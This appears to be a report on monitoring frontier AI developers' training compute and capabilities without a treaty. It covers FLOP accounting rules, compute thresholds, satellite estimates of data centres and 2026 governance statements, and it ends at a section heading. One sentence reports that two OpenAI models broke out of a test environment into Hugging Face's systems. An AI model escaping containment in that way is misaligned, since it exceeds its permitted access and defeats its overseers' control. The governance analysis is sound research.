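# Monitoring AI Developers' Computing Power and Dangerous Capabilities Without a Binding Treaty

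## What monitoring without a treaty means

In AI governance, monitoring means regularly collecting and interpreting evidence about how much computing power the leading AI developers hold and what their models can do. Governments, research groups and the developers themselves all do some of it, though no treaty requires them to. Nuclear inspectors count fuel under agreements that bind states, but no international body has a similar right to enter a data centre and check how its chips have been used. Monitors therefore rely on what developers choose to publish, what domestic laws require developers to disclose, and what outsiders can find out for themselves.

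### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company or institution, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on a chip. The similarly spelled FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second.

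Suppose a developer announces that its latest model used 2×10^26 FLOP. A single chip sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 6,000 years to do that much computation, while 20,000 such chips would need about 116 days. An outsider can therefore use the announced figure to guess how many chips the developer used.

Installed compute is all the chips a developer owns or rents, whatever it uses them for. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. Both can change independently of training compute. For example, a developer could double its chips, use all the new ones to serve customers, and train its next model with no more compute than the last. A build-up is growth over time in a developer's computing power, its models' capabilities, or both.

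A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as autonomous hacking or help with making biological weapons. Researchers look for one by running an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, they might have the model attack a simulated company network and see how far it gets.

The FLOP count and the test score are both indicators, measured quantities that serve as evidence of something people worry about but cannot observe directly. A training run of 2×10^26 FLOP is decent evidence that a model is powerful but poor evidence of which capabilities it has. A threshold is a value of an indicator at which a report, a review or a consultation is due. In arms control a threshold is often a limit that must not be exceeded, but here exceeding it only triggers one of these steps. If governments have agreed to consult whenever a model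 passes 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the example has triggered a consultation without breaking any rule.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

When a developer announces that it trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, other people can monitor its computing power by recording the figure, comparing it with earlier figures from the developer and its rivals, and considering what the trend implies. If the same developer's previous model took 5×10^25 FLOP, its training compute has quadrupled. Monitoring of this kind doesn't establish whether the developer told the truth.

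Checking that is called verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. An auditor could read the developer's records, software could keep logs that are hard to falsify, hardware could attest to what the chips did, or an employee could come forward. The Board regards compute as one of the most promising places to start, because large training runs need a great deal of physical equipment, which is easier to watch than data or algorithms. An auditor therefore has some prospect of checking a claim about FLOP. The Board judges current techniques for examining the inside of a model inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party, so an auditor has very little prospect of checking a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

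Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks a rule, so it requires a rule. If a government had capped training at 10^26 FLOP, it could fine a developer that used 2×10^26 FLOP or cut off its supply of chips. Without a cap, the developer would have broken no rule, even if inspectors had thoroughly confirmed how much compute it used.

A developer's unverified figure is weak evidence, but it gets stronger as other indicators become available to test the same claim. The developer with the most to hide has the most reason to understate, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The Board also expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to build and install, and would begin with simpler tools, including self-reporting. A developer that issues a false figure takes a risk, because the figure has to fit its electricity use,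 its chip orders and what its staff remember, and has to keep fitting them the next year.

### What the missing treaty leaves in

Without a binding treaty, no government owes another an account of its developers' chips or models. A government may still compel developers at home to report to it, and it can choose to share those reports, or a summary of them, with other governments. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, the two countries intend their AI bodies to exchange knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. These bodies include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The ministers wrote that the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

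The simplest borderline case is a company's voluntary report, such as a developer stating on its website that it used 2×10^26 FLOP to train a model. A single report is only a data point, but it becomes part of monitoring once somebody collects the same figure from every developer for each new model.

A state law that requires developers to report their training compute counts as a source of information, even if the state enforces it with fines. Suppose a state requires a report from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and fines those that fail to report. A developer may still train a model ten times larger the next year, as long as it reports again, and no foreign government gains a right to see the reports. If the state instead fined developers for exceeding 10^26 FLOP, the law would be a domestic limit.

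An outsider can monitor computing power without the developer's reports, even if the developer objects, by buying satellite images of a data centre, counting the cooling units and estimating how many chips the site could run. This covers only installed compute, because the images don't show which model the chips were training. If the developer has announced a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP, the outsider can also use the estimate to check that figure, which is verification rather than monitoring. The figure would be in doubt if the developer's known sites were all too small to deliver that much compute in the time available.

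### Where the idea comes from, and what it is for

Much of this goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argued that technical progress kept surprising governments, which managed inflation and road traffic with regular statistics but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measurement continued over time, which can show trends that a single measurement cannot. For example, a government that tracked AI for both attacking and defending computer systems could notice if attack was advancing faster and fund defense.

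Whittlestone and Clark also recognized that the inputs to AI, such as data and computing power, may sometimes give earlier warning than the performance of finished systems. They suggested reading research papers and working out the compute behind each result. This works only while developers publish enough to allow the calculation, and the proposal is now dated. Whittlestone and Clark also explicitly did not want governments to have more access to companies than an ordinary customer. Five years later, monitoring with only that access would miss a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that one of the two was a research system OpenAI had not released,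 so no customer could have tested it.

Early warning is the most obvious purpose of monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments must recognize the need for restraint before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system and before AI can automate AI research. Otherwise, a company could train and release such a system without officials knowing it existed. The paper's proposals include mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and some tracking of progress abroad.

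Monitoring can also help governments agree on the facts. If states disagree about whether a build-up is happening, as well as what to do about it, each may plan for the worst. The UN scientists hope that checked claims could become a common source of information and lower the risk of an arms race.

It is harder for rivals to reassure each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. Whether information would help them depends on whether this is a true prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so in a single round it will race even if it can see that the other has slowed down. Only repeated dealings or penalties change that. But each developer may prefer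 to slow down once it knows that the others have. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good information may be enough to bring about a slowdown in that case. Public statements from inside the companies suggest an assurance game, though such statements are easy to make. Information can also backfire, since a report of 2×10^26 FLOP may alarm a rival that has only reached 10^26.

### The politics in late 2026

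On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They presented this request as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. That work is a modest foundation, because automated research would take place inside a company before it released anything.

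The public list had 1,134 signatories on the day of the launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. A week later it had more than 1,300, according to the US congressman Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Clark signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, though only a minority of their employees signed. A tally in thezvi, which used LinkedIn for staff numbers, put the share of signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Few signatories came from Elon Musk's xAI.

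In early September, the legislators who led the writing of three US state laws on frontier AI safety took a more direct approach. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves.

National leaders followed on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) launched with 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators sufficient access. They called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene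 states when capability thresholds are crossed". This last request is the closest to monitoring as defined here.

Under that wording, the states would meet when a threshold is crossed. The leaders left open which capabilities count, who would measure them, and what the states would do after meeting. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is generous, because the nuclear agency's inspectors work under binding agreements and the Call is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were also missing from the launch list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

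The United States went its own way eight days later. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the last two words being the administration's new term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended and did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. It sets out four layers of control:

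1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

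Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The accord contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit (2026) noted that it does not specify who chooses the external auditors or what standards they apply. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that if governments did not build their own capacity to measure AI, industry would probably fund schemes that suited its commercial interests. That outcome is not inevitable, but the accord has no safeguard against it.

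For anyone outside the companies, the larger gap is that the reports go no further than the board. None of the four layers sends them to a government, a rival developer or the public, and none covers how much computing power a company is gathering. A developer could comply fully with the accord without ever disclosing its 2×10^26 FLOP.

France tried again on 9 November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Call for Control among its foundations. Participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but they set no shared risk limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed both the accord and the Paris Call, while Google, Meta and xAI have signed only the accord. No Chinese company has signed either,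 and China's government joined neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. It has pledged further talks on AI safety with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

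## Measuring the compute used to train a model

A developer that wanted to publish its 2×10^26 FLOP would have to calculate the figure, because no instrument measures it directly. It could multiply the model's size by the amount of training data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Either calculation is quick, but people disagree about which operations to count and how much the total indicates about what a model can do.

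### Two calculations

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a formula that works for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

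For a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) and 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10^13), the answer is 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the work of relating the tokens of a long text to one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a fuller calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of about the same size. The formula gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP and the fuller calculation gave 4.06×10^25, a gap of about 6%. Using the wrong parameter count can cause a much larger error. Many models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. If a tenth of the parameters are active, an outsider who uses the full count gets an estimate ten times too high.

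The hardware calculation needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

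Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. At 30% the estimate falls to 2.3×10^26, and at 50% it rises to 3.9×10^26. That range may be too narrow, since Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%, and the research group Epoch AI assumed only 15–35% for pre-training when it worked out what Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai had spent. The peak speed is also uncertain. A chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the number format can double or halve the estimate.

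When the inputs are known, the two calculations agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators take the geometric mean. A factor of 1.4 hardly matters for telling a 10^25 model from a 10^26 one, but it matters a great deal for establishing whether a developer used a third more compute than last year.

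### Which operations count

The 3.6×10^25 FLOP in the example covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on pre-training the underlying model, and the score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. According to the article, compute for reinforcement learning was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Developers can't sustain that growth once reinforcement learning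 takes up a large share of their chips, but by then it could account for most of the compute used in training.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one, and a narrow definition of training would exclude the operations used for generation. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an extreme case because it learned by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

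Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, raises a similar question. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. But phi-4 is an extreme case, and much synthetic data is left out of the final training set.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", can change the total even more. Suppose the teacher is the model in the example, and the student has a quarter of its parameters and learns from the same 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 9×10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher over those tokens to produce the outputs the student imitates takes another 1.2×10^25, and training the teacher took 3.6×10^25. The developer could report 9×10^24, 2.1×10^25 or 5.7×10^25 FLOP for the same student without making an arithmetic error.

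Developers train many trial versions of a model before the final one. Counting these discarded runs gives a better idea of the developer's resources but a worse idea of what went into the final model, so whether to include them depends on what the figure is for. Products that combine several models also complicate the count. A chatbot, for example, may use one model to write answers and another, trained separately, to filter out harmful ones.

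### The industry's rules and the Commission's

In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* proposing rules for how the industry should measure its own training compute. The European Commission published its own rules in July 2025, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the most thorough critique of the narrower rules. It proposes that developers count all the compute used in developing the final system, except for work that only reduces risks to society.

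| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted error | Shortcuts that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported figure | Reasonable estimates, with reasons |
| Discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count |
| Synthetic data | No specific rule | Count unless the data are public; include rejected samples | Count unless the data are free and open |
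| Training a teacher model | No specific rule | Leave out | Count unless the teacher is free and open |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |

The Forum and the Commission agree on many points, including that an operation counts the same whatever its number format. Their error margins mostly measure different things. The Forum's 5% limits how many small terms a developer may leave out of the calculation, while the Commission's 30% covers all of the developer's possible errors, including those in forecasts made before training ends. Under the Commission's margin, a developer that reports 3.1×10^26 FLOP may have used anything from 2.2 to 4.0×10^26. An outsider who knows everything except the utilisation has about the same uncertainty.

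The Forum and the Commission also treat variants of a model differently. Developers often release several versions of one underlying model. If more than one exceeds a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best in each period of, for example, six months, and the developer may use its own overall judgement to decide which is best. This saves a lot of repetitive paperwork, but it is a poor rule for monitoring dangerous capabilities, because the version most useful to someone making a biological weapon may not be the best overall. The Commission instead treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so later reinforcement learning adds to that model's total compute.

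Experts also disagree about how to count the compute used for models built from other models. The Forum counts separately trained models as one only if the developer combines them and then trains the result further. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the parameters that go into a merged model. In some such cases, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each combined into one would count as 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^26 under the Commission's method. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule would let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

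Casper and colleagues worry most about distillation. They argue that the Forum's rules let a developer leave out the teacher model's compute entirely, and they credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting it. But the final guidelines exempt the teacher's training. The student in the example would come to 2.1×10^25 FLOP if the teacher's outputs count as non-public synthetic data, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If they don't count, it would come to 9×10^24, which is below the threshold.

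Casper and colleagues' best proposal is an itemised report that gives a separate figure for each activity and explains anything left out. Anyone could then add up the items by whichever rule they preferred. This would most help monitors who track growth in compute over time, because a developer that always omits the same tenth of its compute still shows the right growth rate, but one that moves work from pre-training into uncounted distillation seems to have slowed down when it hasn't. However, an itemised report also reveals much of the training recipe, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge is a security risk.

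### What is known about current models

Few developers of leading models publish the numbers needed for either formula. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unusual for developers to report training compute, and found that among the makers of the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or how it had divided its compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, had the same problem when they assembled data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most were open models with published sizes. For the large proprietary ones, the only source they knew of was LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates parameters and training tokens.

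By those estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, took about 4×10^27 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. The GPT-4.5 figure is the product of an outsider's guesses at two undisclosed numbers, so an error in either changes the result proportionally. The trend is better established than any single value. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest estimated training run in Epoch AI's database and finds that its size was still growing exponentially in August 2026, though estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

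### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Measuring training compute is worthwhile only if the figure is evidence of something that matters. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is, because a developer can calculate it before training, can't reduce it without getting a worse model, and generally gets a more capable model by raising it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, make much the same case, and add that compute on this scale costs millions of dollars, so a threshold spares universities and small companies. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers and the study for the Joint Research Centre, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

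There is good evidence that developers can measure compute in advance. They have to reserve tens of thousands of chips, and Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether it will exceed a threshold. But an estimate made before training can include only the work planned by then. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because later fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute and rarely more than 14%. That was sensible in 2024, but it would already have missed about a sixth of the compute used to train R1-Zero.

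It is less clear that developers need large amounts of compute. With a fixed method, less compute produces a weaker model, but developers can improve the method, and the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress, not a way to evade a threshold. This is a fair defence of developers, but a monitor looking for dangerous models would still miss the efficient ones. Distillation also requires a teacher model, which someone must have trained with far more compute, so large training runs are harder to avoid for the field as a whole than for any one model.

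Most of the dispute is about the correlation between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with a model's skill at predicting text, that this skill correlates with broader capabilities, and that capabilities correlate with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

Mertens and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, was associated with training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. On average, ten times as much compute raised a score of 50% to about 69%.

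Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered much more at the frontier, where they attribute 80–90% of performance to it. By their estimate, compute accounts for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the best of the last nine months. These percentages divide up the scores of individual models and are not a correlation across many of them, so they are easy to over-read. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute would have raised a score of 50% only to about 61%. GPT-4.5 scored slightly lower than its estimated compute would predict, which could mean that OpenAI used its compute inefficiently or that the estimate is too high. When they repeated the analysis without the models that relied on such estimates, scale remained the main driver of progress at the frontier. The study left out reasoning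 models, so it is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

Differences in efficiency between individual models are a bigger problem for a compute threshold. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same performance. One company's efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match its inefficient one trained with 4×10^26. On a test of difficult mathematics, the factor was 186. Compute seems to predict narrower abilities less well, and Erben and colleagues likewise conclude that it predicts average performance across many tasks but not performance on a particular task. Dangerous capabilities such as hacking are more like particular tasks than like an average across many.

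### False alarms and missed models

A compute threshold will flag some harmless models. The European Commission gives the examples of weather forecasting, chess and speech transcription models, which may use a lot of compute but do only one thing. More often, the threshold will flag models that would have been impressive two years earlier but are now ordinary. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for this reason, and Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed even 10^26 by 2030.

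Models that a compute threshold misses are more worrying. Epoch AI and its co-writers compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI made by training GPT-4o further with reinforcement learning. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training, yet the score on a set of very hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also spends longer reasoning about each answer. If GPT-4o had fallen just below a threshold, o1 might well have fallen below it too. A developer can also improve a finished model without more training by giving it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code.

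Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would rely on evaluations to establish how dangerous those models are. They compare this to how American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they begin a full risk assessment. Pistillo and colleagues similarly treat a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny. Even the Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities, and regards compute as a substitute until those are ready.

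Using compute only to select models for further testing deals well with false alarms. If a weather model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, an evaluator can confirm in an afternoon that it only forecasts the weather. But this does little about dangerous models below the threshold, because they are never selected for testing. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other criteria, such as the number of users, but a model has no users before its release. A more promising idea, from Erben and colleagues, is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Its developer has either used more compute than it reported or found a much more efficient method, and a monitor would want to know about both.

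## Estimating a developer's chips and data centres from outside

A developer's installed compute shows how much it could have used for a training run, but not how much it did use. If a model performs much better than its declared training compute would suggest, an outsider can ask whether the developer had enough chips to use more than it declared.

These estimates don't require the developer's consent, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives this as a key reason why outsiders can find such sites. Other evidence, such as permits, depends more on local openness. Local governments in the United States typically post permits online, but practice varies a good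 deal elsewhere, and without permits it is much harder to tell what a company plans to build.

### From satellite images to FLOP/s

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or earlier images. They then look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A series of images shows when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Permits can provide details that the images leave out. For example, diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity.

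Three short calculations then lead from the cooling equipment to computing speed:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ draw per chip

FLOP/s = chips × peak speed of each chip

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than that equipment, such as lighting. Epoch AI works out a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The power draw per chip includes a share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network.

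Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of outside estimates because less official paperwork is available. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that land clearing began in October 2023. It counts a building as operational once the building looks complete and images show coloured smears on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans are turning. By that standard, one building was running in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third in August 2026.

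According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an account of Epoch AI's findings, the cooling equipment on these three buildings and a fourth, not yet in use, has a capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had filled about 76% of its racks, the reported rate for the wider Horinger development area, and estimated the IT power of the three running buildings at 170 MW. From Huawei's chip sales, it inferred that these three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Dividing the IT power by the number of chips gives roughly 1,500 watts per chip.

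Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. A 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, and the whole Horinger site comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6×10^20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the site could complete the earlier example's training run of 2×10^26 operations in about 36 days, or about 72 days with 16-bit numbers. The images don't show whether Huawei has ever used it for such a run.

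### The margin of error

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means 120 to 240 MW and, if every other assumption holds, 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. Those assumptions could easily be wrong. For example, if Huawei had filled every rack, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000. Epoch AI checked its cooling figure of 286 MW against the substation, which can supply 304 MW, and the backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. Both support the estimate of the buildings' capacity, but neither shows how full the buildings are.

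The method has done well at sites with better records. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow stated in a permit. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six sources with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. The cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other values available for comparison. However, the researchers had tuned the model partly on those same values, so it will probably do somewhat worse on a new site. Misidentified equipment can also make the estimate badly wrong. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that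 size, but a smaller error would have been harder to notice.

Electrical power is also a poor guide to computing power unless the analyst knows which chips a data centre uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Omaha site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1.4 times the power of Horinger but about 2.5 times the compute. Epoch AI expects Omaha's power to grow by two-thirds and its compute to more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028. Satellite images would show the new cooling equipment but not the better chips, so a monitor who tracked only megawatts would underestimate the growth in compute.

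### Checking against sales and spending

The simplest check is to count the chips that manufacturers sell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes sales estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The sales figures set an upper limit, because the world's data centres can't contain more chips than manufacturers have made.

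Site estimates miss a large share of the world's AI compute. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of it, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is in sites below 100 MW, which are less likely to make the news, and some may be in buildings that the cooling model can't handle. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

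Company accounts provide another check. Epoch AI assumes that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going on servers and networks and $12 billion on land and construction. A company that spent $19 billion on AI data centres could have added about 500 MW. But a company's accounts cover all its sites, and often other investment too, so this method works better for a whole company than for a single data centre. It also works better in the United States than in China. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that the energy company Envision built the first 120 MW of its Galaxy campus, in Inner Mongolia, for about a fifth of what comparable American projects cost.

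A check is useful only if it is independent of the estimate. Epoch AI calculated Horinger's $6.4 billion cost from its IT power, so the cost can't confirm the power. Its estimate of how many chips xAI owns also comes from its study of xAI's data centres. Epoch AI leaves out such figures when it infers which chips a site contains. Still, a large share of the public evidence comes from this one group. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, also uses satellite images but sells its results privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

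### Where the compute is

In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) had found the same American and Chinese shares in a dataset of about 500 clusters that they assembled from public sources.

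Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset of known clusters held only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. It included less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself, and about 2% of those that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Companies may keep quiet about their clusters so that competitors can't tell how far ahead or behind they are, and many announce only the largest. Chinese owners also have reason to fear sanctions. After announcements of Chinese supercomputers led the United States to impose sanctions over possible military use, China published less, and in 2022 it stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers.

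Pilz and colleagues nevertheless think the national shares are about right, because they seem to have found similar fractions of Chinese and American capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) are more cautious and treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead uses customs records, and estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate of the American share therefore looks fairly reliable, more so than the Chinese one.

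The gap between individual sites is wider. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated Horinger by a factor of 1.4 and overestimated Colossus 2 by as much, the figure would only rise to about 14%. But this comparison covers only two sites, and China's share of the world's compute is well above what it might suggest.

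### Rented, busy, smuggled and military chips

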